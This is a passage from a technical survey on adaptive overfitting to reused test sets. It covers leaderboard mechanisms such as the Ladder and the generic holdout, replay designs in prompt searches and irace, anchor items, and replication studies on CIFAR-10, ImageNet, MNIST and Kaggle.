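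In the second test, they used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests. The rankings barely changed. In the top ten of the final ranking, sixth and eighth place swapped, and on the public leaderboard three neighbouring places changed order. These changes were too small for the data to distinguish from chance, since only two of the top ten public submissions differed significantly from the first. The test shows that the Ladder did little harm to honest participants, but not how much overfitting it would prevent, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

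Zheng exploits a weakness in the parameter-free version. The attacker submits an answer sheet that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero and submits again. If both changes are right, the score rises by 2/*n*. The two sheets differ on only two items, so the standard error of the difference is about √2/*n*, and the gain passes the test. The attacker keeps the change and tries another pair. A fixed step size would block this attack because the required gain would be the same however similar the two submissions were.

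*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can also overfit severely when the test set is small, as is common in biomedical contests such as the DREAM challenges. The paper replaces the Ladder's significance test with one based on the Bayesian bootstrap, which recomputes a score many times with random weights on the items. The new test also works for measures other than accuracy.

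### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) shows that the cube root is unavoidable for any leaderboard that releases accurate scores. Random guesses soon stop setting records, so an attacker needs another way to keep getting feedback. Suppose the attacker knows the answers to some easy test questions. The attacker first answers these wrongly, then corrects a few in each submission while guessing at the harder questions. Each submission now beats the last and earns a score.

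With a step of η, the attacker can collect about 1/η scores this way, and a majority vote over them produces a bias of about √(1/(η*n*)). A larger step reduces this bias but makes the displayed scores coarser. No step size brings both the bias and the rounding error below the order of *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which is 4.6 points for 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors.

Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to each comparison and to each released score. By the same privacy argument as for Thresholdout, the worst-case error falls to about *n*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 2.5 points for 10,000 items, again before constants and logarithms. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, less than the proof requires, removed most of the effect of a majority vote. That noise is still 3 points on a test of 10,000 items, more than the difference between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

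Hardt also proved that any clear improvement on *n*<sup>−0.4</sup> would improve the known methods for answering every adaptive question, and took this as a sign that progress would be hard. Gribelyuk and colleagues improved on those methods in 2026, which removes the obstacle, but a better method for general questions does not automatically give a better leaderboard.

### The generic holdout

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) limits the result of each test to one bit. A scientist explores one part of the data freely, forms a hypothesis, and chooses a statistical test for it. A program runs the test on the holdout and reports only whether the hypothesis passed or failed, without showing the *p*-value, the probability that a false hypothesis would do as well by chance. The scientist may revise the hypothesis and try again, but must stop after a set number of confirmations.

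If each test has a false-positive rate of at most *p*, and the scientist tests at most *s* hypotheses and stops after *c* confirmations, the probability of confirming any false hypothesis is at most *s<sup>c</sup>p*. With one confirmation this is *sp*, the ordinary correction for a list fixed in advance, because every answer before the first confirmation is "fail". The scientist could have assumed those failures and written down the whole sequence of hypotheses without using the holdout. In practice, the program saves the scientist from having to invent the fiftieth hypothesis before knowing whether the first 49 have failed.

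Suppose we are testing whether a prompt's true accuracy is above 70%, using a holdout of 10,000 questions. To keep the chance of any false confirmation below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the test must require a score of about 72.2%. For a million attempts, the required score rises to only 72.9%. For 1,000 attempts with three confirmations allowed, it is 73.4%. These stricter thresholds make the test less sensitive, so a prompt with a true accuracy of 71% would nearly always fail the 72.2% test.

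Nakkiran and Błasiok contrast the generic holdout with Thresholdout, which uses up its budget on hypotheses that fit the training data but not the holdout. An unrestrained search produces many such hypotheses. The generic holdout can reject exponentially many of them, but the scientist does not learn how close a rejected hypothesis came to passing. For anyone who needs a *p*-value for a confirmed result, Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest a separate small holdout.

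The same bound applies when nearly all hypotheses pass and the program stops after a few failures. A journal could use this version for a shared data set by keeping some of the data secret and checking each accepted paper against it. *SparseValidate*, which Dwork and colleagues published alongside Thresholdout, works the same way. Researchers have since tried one-bit feedback on AI agents that do machine-learning research.

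### Costs in use

| | Thresholdout | Ladder | Generic holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Does this training average hold on new items? | How good is the best submission so far? | Is this hypothesis confirmed? |
| What uses up the budget | Disagreements between training set and holdout | New records, at most about 1/η | Confirmations |
| What is nearly free | Agreements | Submissions that set no record | Failures |
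| What the user loses | Exact holdout averages, and all answers once the budget is gone | Scores of other submissions, and gains smaller than a step | All scores |

A budget works only if the operator knows who is using it. The Ladder normally keeps a separate record for each team, so a team with several accounts can collect several sets of scores. Zheng's bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. Someone who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, which removes the protection. If the leaderboard shows exact ranks, two accounts are enough to reach a perfect score even when all scores are hidden. The attacker changes one answer, submits the changed set from the second account, and sees from the ranking whether the change was right.

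Blum and Hardt offer a stricter design that keeps one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team, so a team gains nothing from extra accounts. A developer can have a similar problem without cheating when searching for prompts, because ten restarts on the same items, each with its own record, reveal more about the test set than one search does.

Few leaderboards have adopted any of these mechanisms. When Blum and Hardt wrote their paper, Kaggle limited how often a team could submit and kept part of the test data for the final ranking. It also rounded scores to five decimal places, which would hide nothing on a 4,000-item test, where accuracy changes in steps of 0.00025. Language model benchmarks often reveal much more. All four that Allouah and Duchi attacked have public results for every item, which readers want for their own comparisons.

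Researchers may show some restraint themselves by responding only to clear improvements in the test score. Hardt and Recht call this the leaderboard principle and attribute it to the pressure to publish new records. The restraint is lost if they also privately adjust their models in response to small changes in the score.

A prompt search can follow the Ladder more strictly, since its developer controls both the scores and the program that proposes candidates. The program would keep a candidate only if it beat the incumbent by a fixed margin, and would give the proposing model no information about rejected candidates. It would also have to withhold the questions that a candidate got wrong, which many search loops pass to the model. Even then, selection sets are often too small for the theorems to give a useful guarantee. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points takes about 1,000 items,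 and 1 point takes about a million, while prompt searches often use 300 items or fewer. A margin may still reduce overfitting on sets of that size.

### Limits of the guarantees

Each guarantee assumes that the items are independent draws from one population and that the analyst sees the holdout only through the mechanism. The guarantees therefore don't extend to a population that has changed. For example, a leaderboard can correctly report a model's accuracy on one source of photographs while the model does much worse on another. The guarantees don't cover leakage either.

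Even an accurate leaderboard may rank two close competitors wrongly. Under Zheng's analysis, with η set to the best precision the test set supports, a participant can be confident of being better than another only if their displayed scores differ by more than 2η. The generic holdout protects against false confirmations but not missed discoveries. Nakkiran and Błasiok note that a program that rejected every hypothesis would meet the same guarantee.

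The Ladder's guarantee also depends on having a single ranking, and weakens when users can weight several criteria as they like.

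## How fresh items, replayed items and mixtures work

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect one set of items by hiding scores from the people who submit. A developer who owns the items and runs the search can also change the items between rounds. But the program must then run the incumbent on the new items as well, and the supply of new items may run out.

### The designs

Most search loops use one fixed selection set. They score every candidate in every round on the same items, and they need to run the incumbent on those items only once. The whole search uses very few items, but it keeps adapting to them.

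A loop can instead draw a new set of items every round. The incumbent's luck on old items then does not affect the next comparison. A search of ten rounds with 200 items per round needs 2,000 items.

Partial replay lies between these two. If half of the items in each round after the first are replayed, the same ten rounds need 1,100 items, made up of 200 for the first round and 100 for each of the other nine.

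Any of these designs can end with a confirmation step, in which the developer scores the final program on a held-out set.

Existing tools mostly reuse their items. Hu and Tang describe how several of them work. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, tries each new prompt on a few training items and then runs the promising ones on a fixed validation set. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, writes all its candidate instructions at the start and searches among them using validation scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, two agents that rewrite their own code, test their variants on progressively larger subsets of tasks. These staged tests save runs on weak candidates but don't by themselves supply fresh items.

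### One round of partial replay

In the pseudocode below, *n* is the number of items per round, *K* the number of candidates and *r* the share of replayed items.

```
replayed   = r*n items, drawn from those the incumbent has already run on
fresh      = (1-r)*n items that the search has never used
candidates = K new proposals based on the incumbent

run the incumbent on fresh
run every candidate on replayed + fresh

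for each candidate:
    gain = its average score on replayed + fresh
           minus the incumbent's average on the same items

if the largest gain > margin:
    incumbent = the candidate with that gain

add the items and all their scores to the replay buffer
```

Setting *r* to 1 gives the fixed selection set, and setting it to 0 gives a new set every round. The margin can be zero, in which case the program accepts any improvement.

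The program draws replayed items only from those the incumbent has already run on. If it drew from the whole buffer, it would also have to run the incumbent on some old items, which would cancel the saving. A new incumbent has run only on the current round's items, so the next round's replayed items must come from these. If the incumbent changes every round and half of each round's items are replays, only a quarter of a round's items are still in use two rounds later.

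An item is fresh for one round only, because the program then uses it to choose a winner.

Replaying questions that the proposing model has seen as failures would favor the new candidates. In their main study, Hu and Tang therefore took the failure examples from a separate pool of 256 items that the loop never used for selection.

### Why candidates should share items

Suppose a program scores two candidates on the same *n* items. Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the variances of their scores on a single item, and let *c* be the covariance, which is positive if the candidates tend to get the same items right. The difference between their averages is the average of *n* differences, one per item, and each of these has a variance of *v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*c*. Therefore

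Var(difference) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*c*) / *n*

If each candidate gets its own random items, their scores are independent and *c* vanishes. The variance is then (*v*₁ + *v*₂) / *n*.

Suppose the program uses 200 items and two candidates each answer 70% of all questions correctly, so the variance per item is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the correlation between their answers is 0.6, their covariance *c* is 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126.

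- On the same items, the variance is (0.42 − 0.252) / 200 and the standard error is 2.9 points.
- On different items, the variance is 0.42 / 200 and the standard error is 4.6 points.

If the candidates were tested on different items, each would need 500 to reach a standard error of 2.9 points. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for a light rewrite, the standard error on 200 shared items falls to 1.4 points.

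Hu and Tang write the same variance in terms of disagreement. If two candidates disagree on a share *q* of all items and their true difference in accuracy is Δ, the variance per item is *q* − Δ². In the example, Δ is zero and *q* is 0.168, so only about 34 of the 200 questions affect the comparison.

Luo and colleagues use the covariance to explain why their shared core of items helps. Successive versions of an agent program agree on most tasks, so testing them on the same tasks removes much of the noise from each comparison. The team also found that testing close candidates on shared items ranked them more reliably than testing them on separate items.

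Candidates can share items without reusing old ones. If the program draws 200 new items and runs both the incumbent and its challengers on all of them, the comparison is fully paired and uses only fresh items.

### Cost and carried-over luck

Under full reuse, each round after the first costs *Kn* runs, because the program already has the incumbent's results. With all-fresh items the incumbent must run on them too, so a round costs (*K* + 1)*n*. With a replayed share *r*, the *K* candidates run on all *n* items and the incumbent runs only on the (1 − *r*)*n* fresh ones, for a total of

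*Kn* + (1 − *r*)*n*

All-fresh rounds take only slightly more runs than full reuse when a round has many candidates. With 20 candidates and 100 items, they take 2,100 runs instead of 2,000. With a single candidate, they take twice as many.

A developer with one candidate per round can run both the candidate and the incumbent on the same fresh items, or run only the candidate on new items and reuse the incumbent's old score on old items. For the same number of runs, the paired comparison is more precise whenever the correlation between the two programs' results is above 0.5. Suppose the budget is 200 runs. Using all of them on the candidate gives the unpaired standard error of 4.6 points, if the incumbent's old score also came from 200 items. Running both programs on the same 100 fresh items gives √(0.168 / 100), or 4.1 points. The paired comparison on fresh items also removes the incumbent's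 earlier luck, which the old score includes in full.

To see how much luck partial replay lets through, let *b* be the incumbent's lucky error, meaning the amount by which its average on the old items exceeds its true accuracy. Consider a new candidate whose answers don't share this luck. On the fresh items its measured gain is right on average. On the replayed items it is too low by *b*. The replayed items make up a share *r* of the total, so on average

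measured gain = true gain − *rb*

If *b* is 4 points and *r* is 0.5, the candidate starts with a handicap of 2 points. A candidate that is truly 2 points better than the incumbent will therefore look equally good on average. The table gives the cost and the handicap for 4 candidates and 200 items a round.

| Share replayed | Runs per round | New items per round | Handicap when *b* is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
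| 100% | 800 | 0 | 4 points |
| 75% | 850 | 50 | 3 points |
| 50% | 900 | 100 | 2 points |
| 0% | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |

A candidate that inherits a share *h* of the incumbent's luck has a smaller handicap, *r*(1 − *h*)*b*. In the 50% row, a light rewrite that keeps 90% of the incumbent's answers would have a handicap of 0.2 points. Its comparison with the incumbent is nearly fair, but both scores are too high.

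The calculation treats the incumbent's stored results as fixed, but a model may answer the same question differently from run to run. If so, some of the luck in those results comes from random variation in the incumbent's answers, and rerunning it on the old items would remove that part. The luck in which items the developer drew would remain.

### What fresh items do not fix

Fresh items remove the incumbent's old luck, but they can't remove the luck of the current round. Hu and Tang's selection model separates the two. In their model, the measured gain of each candidate is the sum of three parts:

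- its true gain, which varies across candidates around a mean μ with a standard deviation *s*
- a shared error, which is the same for all candidates in the round because they all face the same incumbent on the same items
- an error of its own, with a standard deviation *e*<sub>own</sub>

If the round's items happen to suit the incumbent poorly, the shared error makes all the candidates look better by comparison. This doesn't change which one ranks first, but it can affect whether the best one appears to beat the incumbent.

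Hu and Tang's first proposition gives the average amount by which the best of *K* candidates overstates its gain:

overstatement = κ<sub>*K*</sub> × *e*<sub>own</sub>² / √(*s*² + *e*<sub>own</sub>²) + the mean of the shared error

Here κ<sub>*K*</sub> is the earlier multiplier for the best of *K* candidates, which is 1.03 for *K* = 4 and 1.77 for *K* = 16. On fresh items the shared error has a mean of zero, but the other term is positive whenever there is any noise.

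In the earlier example, 200 items gave a standard error of 2.9 points. If candidates share about half of the variance, as in Hu and Tang's data, each candidate's own error is about 2 points. Suppose the true gains also have a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured gain of the best of 4 candidates is then about 1.5 points too high on average, and that of the best of 16 is about 2.6 points too high. With only 16 fresh items, the measured gain of the best of 4 would be about 7 points too high.

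On replayed items, the mean of the shared error is no longer zero. For candidates that don't inherit the incumbent's luck, it equals −*rb*, the handicap from the previous calculation. This handicap and the selection bias have opposite signs, so the measured gain from a single accepted step may look less biased on replayed items than on fresh ones. With a handicap of 2 points, the measured gain of the best of 4 candidates in the example would be half a point too low on average.

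The reverse holds for the score itself if candidates inherit the luck. Suppose that each round's selection adds *g* points of luck to the winner's score and that every candidate inherits all of the incumbent's luck on the replayed items. The inflation after the next round is then *rb* + *g*, where *b* is the inflation now. Over many rounds it settles at

*g* / (1 − *r*)

With *g* at 1.5 points, the inflation settles at 1.5 points if all items are fresh, 3 points if half are replayed, and 6 points if three quarters are. If all items are replayed, it grows without limit. The model assumes that the program accepts a new candidate every round, but real loops accept fewer, and real rewrites lose some of the lucky gains. Still, the formula suggests that replacing half of the items each round prevents most of the build-up.

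A search can also get worse when it uses fresh items. Hu and Tang's third proposition covers the case in which every candidate is truly worse than the incumbent by the same amount, |μ|, and the program draws a new selection set each round. With some probability *p*, the best-scoring candidate beats the incumbent by luck and the program accepts it. True performance therefore falls by |μ|*p* per round on average, even though each accepted candidate scored higher than the incumbent.

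In the numerical case, suppose every candidate is 2 points worse than the incumbent. With 4 candidates and 200 fresh items, the program accepts one in about half of the rounds. Each accepted change appears to gain about 2 points but actually loses 2. After 20 rounds the program has lost about 20 points, while the accepted gains in its log add up to a rise of about 20. With 16 candidates, the program accepts a change in about three quarters of the rounds. With 4 candidates and 800 items, it does so in a little over a fifth.

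Assuming that proposals stay harmful by a fixed amount is a simplification, but Hu and Tang did find that most rewrites after the first one hurt performance. A fixed selection set gives some protection against harmful rewrites. If luck raised the incumbent's score by 4 points and new candidates don't share that luck, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse would need 6 points of its own luck to be accepted, which would rarely happen. The lock-in that keeps out good candidates therefore also keeps out bad ones. This may be why, in the one setting where Hu and Tang compared fixed and fresh sets, the loop with fresh sets accepted more changes but ended with a smaller real gain.

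A margin in the acceptance rule also works on fresh items. If the candidates' errors are independent, the rule with the best expected result for a single round accepts the top-scoring candidate only when its measured gain exceeds −μ*e*²/*s*², where μ is the average true gain of the proposals, *s* is the spread of those gains and *e* is the standard error of the comparison. If the average proposal does 2 points of harm, the spread is 2 points and the standard error is 2.9, the margin is 4.2 points. If the average proposal is neutral, the margin is zero. Developers rarely know μ and *s* in advance, and estimating them takes a pilot run with many more items.

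### Confirmation on untouched items

Every design leaves some overstatement, so a developer who wants to know the real gain needs items the search never used. Scoring the starting prompt and the final one on *m* such items takes 2*m* runs, however long the search was. With the disagreement rate from the example, 64 items give a standard error of 5.1 points, 200 give 2.9 and 1,000 give 1.3. The estimate has no selection bias as long as the developer checks only one final candidate and accepts the result. If the developer resumes the search after a disappointing result, these items become part of the selection set.

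A program can also confirm its choice within each round. In a rule that Hu and Tang call select-then-confirm, the program chooses the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Choosing among *K* candidates then can't bias the comparison on the second half. But that comparison uses only half the items, so with 200 items in total its standard error is 4.1 points instead of 2.9. The protection also weakens if the next round uses the same two halves.

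Some methods call a final choice on old items "confirmation". Luo and colleagues score most candidates on 60 of 300 tasks during the search, then run a knockout at the end. The knockout first scores all candidates on the same 30 tasks. The best 30 candidates go on to 60 tasks, the best 15 to 120, and the best 8 to all 300. With 80 candidates, the search scores 10 on all 300 tasks and 70 on 60 tasks. This takes 7,200 runs, or 30% of the 24,000 needed to run every candidate on every task. The knockout adds at most 5,640 runs, and fewer in practice because it reuses results from the search and runs only what is missing.

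The knockout makes the final choice more reliable, because the last eight candidates all have complete scores. But it uses the selection set's tasks, so the winner's score is still inflated. Luo and colleagues measured the winners' performance on a separate test set.

### Elitist racing in irace

The best-established form of partial replay comes from tuning the settings of optimization algorithms, such as solvers for delivery routes. In this field, a candidate is a *configuration* and an item is a problem *instance*. The tool irace runs a series of races. Each race tests many configurations on one instance after another and drops the poor ones along the way, so most runs go to configurations that might win.

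*Non-Elitist Selection Can Improve the Performance of Irace* (Ye, Vermetten and colleagues, 2022) outlines how irace searches. It samples a first set of configurations at random and races them, and the best survivors become the *elites*. It then samples new configurations near the elites and races them against the elites, repeating this step until the budget runs out. The number of races depends on the number of settings. With 11 settings, irace plans 5 races and gives the first a fifth of the budget.

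The user guide for irace gives the order of instances within a race:

1. All configurations, including the elites, run on new instances. The default is one new instance per race.
2. The new configurations then run on the instances from the previous race. The elites already have results for most of these, so they rarely need to run again.
3. When all the configurations left have met the old instances, the race continues with more new ones. By default it ends after two statistical tests in which no configuration drops out.

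The tool runs its first statistical test after five instances and another after each further instance. By default it uses the Friedman test, which compares how the configurations rank on each instance. It can drop a new configuration after any test, but it can't drop an elite until the race reaches the last old instance. One bad result on a new instance therefore can't eliminate an elite that did well on ten others.

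Suppose we compare 3 elites that already have results on 10 instances with 20 new configurations. Running all 23 on one new instance and the 20 newcomers on the 10 old ones takes at most 223 runs, while running all 23 on 11 new instances would take 253. The actual number of runs is lower than 223 because most newcomers drop out early.

With one new instance for every ten old ones, about 91% of the instances in this comparison are replays, so nearly all of an elite's luck carries over into it. The effect of that luck shrinks as the elite survives and runs on more instances. If its average was 4 points too good on its first 10 instances, and it then runs on 30 others without any new luck, its average over all 40 is 1 point too good. Assuming no new luck is generous, since an elite that survives more races has probably been lucky in some of them too.

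When users turn off the elitist rule, irace draws new instances for every race and can drop an elite at any time, which is the all-fresh design. The developers made elitist racing the default, according to the irace change log.

The guide also advises against correcting the tests for multiple comparisons, because stricter tests tend to stall the search. Without the correction, the tool wrongly eliminates some candidates so that the search can progress, and it relies on later instances to identify candidates that did well by luck.

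After its main races, irace uses any remaining budget for a post-selection race among configurations it has already tried. If the budget allows, it runs the best ones on instances it has never used. Otherwise, it runs configurations that have been tested on fewer instances than the best one. Version 4.4.3 of irace (2026) runs this race only if elitist racing is on. The race can still change the winner, so an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance needs separate test instances, which irace also supports.

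The design depends on a supply of new instances. If an algorithm always gives the same result on an instance and the user provides a limited list, irace stops adding instances once it has used the whole list and reuses the same set from then on. A prompt search on a benchmark of 2,000 questions would also run out of new questions. At 200 questions a round, they would last 10 rounds if every question were new, or 19 if half the questions in each round after the first were replayed.

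Ye and colleagues studied a different kind of elitism, in how irace chooses parents for the next round. By default, irace keeps the top-ranked survivors. Their version keeps the best one and chooses the others at random from the remaining survivors, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one type of configuration. This gave better typical results on travelling-salesman problems, though with more variation between runs, and worse results on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. All their experiments kept irace's elitist rule for instances.

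### Over-tuning, ParamILS and SMAC

Researchers in this field call adaptive overfitting *over-tuning*. Hu and Tang cite irace and ParamILS (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009) as tools that guard against it. ParamILS and its successor SMAC test one challenger at a time instead of running separate races, and they evaluate the incumbent on more instances as the search goes on.

The main version of ParamILS accepts a challenger only if it has run on at least as many instances as the incumbent and does at least as well on the instances they share. When the search finds an improvement, it gives the winner some extra runs, so a configuration that keeps winning accumulates many runs.

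SMAC runs the incumbent on one more instance before each challenge, up to a limit. The challenger starts with a single instance from the incumbent's record. As long as its average is no worse than the incumbent's on the same instances, it gets two more, then four, and so on. SMAC drops it if it falls behind at any check. It becomes the incumbent only if it has run on every instance in the record and its average is still no worse.

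Suppose the incumbent has a record of 40 instances. SMAC compares a challenger with it after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 40 instances, so it usually rejects a poor challenger after a few runs and runs only a competitive one on all 40. The early checks also reject some good challengers, because SMAC compares plain averages and one unlucky instance at the start is enough to end a challenge.

Both methods replay old instances for the challenger and use fresh ones for the incumbent. The comparison stays paired, and each fresh instance moves a lucky incumbent's average towards its true performance. In SMAC, such an incumbent can therefore lose its lead even when no good challenger appears. This never happens in a prompt search with a fixed selection set, because the incumbent's score is never updated.

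### Anchor items

Partial replay compares a candidate with the current incumbent. Comparing scores from different rounds is harder, because the new items in one round may be easier than those in another. Educational testers have the same problem with exams that change every year, and they solve it by repeating some questions, called *anchor items*, in successive versions. If this year's students do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the remaining questions, this year's new questions are probably harder.

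Testers usually do the calculation with a statistical model of the answers. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty β. The probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>). Suppose all the anchors have difficulty 0 and a candidate gets 73% of them right, so its ability is about 1. If it gets 50% of a set of new items right, those items have a difficulty of about 1. A later candidate that sees only the new items and gets 62% of them right has an ability of about 1.5, so it would have scored about 82% on the anchors.

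Researchers have begun to apply this method to language models. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, calibrates an initial group of datasets on reference models and then adds new datasets one at a time. It estimates the difficulty of the new items while holding the earlier values constant, so old scores remain comparable. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds a set of anchors for each category of question and later attaches newly generated items to the same scale. It keeps an item as an anchor only if at least one model in a reference panel gets it right between 20% and 80% of the time, because items that every model nearly always passes or fails provide little information about which model is better.

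Anchors also go out of date. When a model is much stronger or weaker than the reference panel, few anchors are near its level, and the method generates new items to fill the gap. A prompt search may reach this point as its candidates improve. An item that candidates get right half the time has a variance of 0.25, while one they get right 95% of the time has a variance of about 0.05 and rarely shows a difference between two candidates.

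Luo and colleagues use a similar model within a search. Their shared core consists of the 54 tasks on which the first ten candidates' results were most divided, and the method updates its choice of the other 6 as results come in. A plain average over these tasks isn't comparable with an average over all 300, so the model predicts each candidate's results on the tasks that candidate skipped. The task parameters stay fixed during the search, so every candidate is scored on the same scale.

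Item sets with no items in common can also be linked if the same test-takers answer all of them. For one benchmark, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) split 1,045 items into 10 groups and calibrated each group on the same 4,680 models. This works when a large archive of results already exists, but a search has no such archive for its own candidates. Running every candidate on every new item would take more evaluations than the replay was meant to save.

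Anchors don't remove the winner's curse, and they can cause it to inflate scores on fresh items too. If the incumbent's score on the anchors is 4 points too high by luck, a new set of equal difficulty will look about 4 points harder. Adjusting for this apparent difficulty adds the 4 points back to the scores on the new set. A search that uses anchors for its scale should therefore estimate the difficulty of new items from programs that it did not select on those anchors, such as the starting prompt or a few unrelated models.

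### Retiring a test set

*Dive into Deep Learning* advises using each round's test set for selection in the next round and testing on new items. This suits projects whose rounds last weeks or months, such as successive releases of a model.

Suppose a team starts with 300 items and collects 300 new ones each round. In the first round it selects on the initial 300 and tests the winner on the new ones. In the second it selects on all 600 and tests on another 300, and in the tenth it selects on 3,000. Because the selection set grows, the bias within each round shrinks, and the bias carried over from the first items makes up a smaller part of the total.

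Each test score is unbiased because only one candidate is scored on the new items before the team uses them for any decision. The team can then act freely on the result, since it will never use those items as a test again. When partial replay uses fresh items to help choose the winner, the choice improves but the winner's score on those items is no longer unbiased.

Selection takes more runs as the set grows. With 20 candidates, the tenth round takes 60,000 runs, ten times as many as the first. A team that can't do that many runs can score each round's candidates on a random sample of the retired items, or drop the oldest ones.

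Test scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable because they come from different items. To measure progress between two rounds, the team should also run the previous winner on the new test set, which takes 300 more runs and gives a paired comparison. Selection doesn't inflate the previous winner's score on those items, because the team chose it before collecting them. The new winner's score isn't inflated either, as long as the team reports the result whatever it is. If the team releases only the winners that pass the test, the reported gains will again be too high on average.

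## What public benchmarks and competitions show

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for decades, tuning thousands of models on the same items with exact scores and no protection against overfitting. If ordinary research matched the worst case, scores on these benchmarks would now be far too high. Several groups have checked this by scoring published models on new items of the same kind.

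### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small color photographs in ten categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of unseen images for it and found that the accuracy of a broad range of deep learning models fell by 4 to 10 percentage points (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, 2018). They extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

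"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing models on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images came from Tiny Images, the larger collection that supplied the original ones, and two of the researchers labeled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out those that showed the right object, and built a set of 10,000 images. The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

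Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

- the *adaptivity gap*, by which tuning has raised the old score above the model's true accuracy on the old population
- the *distribution gap*, which arises if the new images come from a slightly different population
- the sampling error of the new test set

With 10,000 images, chance rarely moves a score by more than a point, so most of the drop must come from the two gaps. The team couldn't separate them using a single model, so it compared models from a decade of research. Developers of later models had more past results to learn from, so adaptive overfitting should have made those models lose the most, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the deep-learning era fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third place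 and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

Some of this pattern comes from the ceiling at 100%, because a model that is nearly always right loses fewer points on harder images. Recht and colleagues therefore also use a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every model should fall equally on this scale. By their published scores, the best CIFAR-10 model and the method from before deep networks both fall by 0.45. On ImageNet, the top model falls by 0.36, and an older method whose accuracy dropped from 35.1% to 24.1% falls by 0.32. The 0.04 difference between the two ImageNet models is worth about one point of accuracy. Either overfitting that grew over the years or a wider spread of difficulty among the new images could explain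 this difference.

The team also showed how much the choice of images matters. For each image, they recorded the share of workers who selected it as an example of its category. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels.

| How the images were chosen | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' shares | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
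| Share of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest shares in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy on the sets differs by 14 points, as much as the full range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet (2012). But the first set closely matched the original images' average share of 0.71 and still produced the largest drop. The experiment shows that small changes in procedure can cause a drop this large, but it does not establish which change caused this one.

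The design also can't detect overfitting that affects all models equally. If years of tuning had raised every old score by the same amount, the ranking would be the same. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this would probably require new images from exactly the same population, which neither benchmark had.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, has more than 30,000 citations by Hardt and Recht's count. Its creators prepared 60,000 test images in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out the original processing steps by trial and error, traced every MNIST digit to its source and rebuilt the missing 50,000. These digits came from the same collection as the official ones and no one had tuned a model on them, so they could serve as a fresh test set.

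| Method | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best ensemble | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did worse on the recovered digits, by 0.08 to 0.41 points. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all ran on the same 10,000 digits, and a slightly easy sample would improve all their scores. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors for LeNet-5 and 1.3 for nearest neighbors, which has very little to tune. The official set is also not quite a random sample, because nearly half of it is a consecutive block of digits written by only 48 US Census Bureau employees. Yadav and Bottou note, though, that these images are clean and add few errors.

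The ranking barely changed. In the table, only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swap places, and they differ by 0.04 points on the old digits and 0.02 on the new.

Yadav and Bottou attribute this to paired comparison. Suppose one classifier gets 200 of the 10,000 digits wrong and another gets 170 wrong, with 40 digits missed only by the first and 10 missed only by the second. We can conclude with 95% confidence that the first is worse, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the first classifier's error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point either way, more than the 0.3-point gap between the two. Choices between models can therefore stay reliable long after the scores have stopped being exact. The calculation assumes the comparisons were fixed in advance, so it does not cover a search that adapts to each result.

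### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions remove the data shift by splitting the test items at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for every item without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only the public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. Tuning can inflate only the public score, so the difference between the two scores estimates the inflation.

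Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, because for these they could calculate how far chance alone would move a score. In 33 of the 34, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. In the other, where they did not, the organizers confirmed that the data had not been split properly at random.

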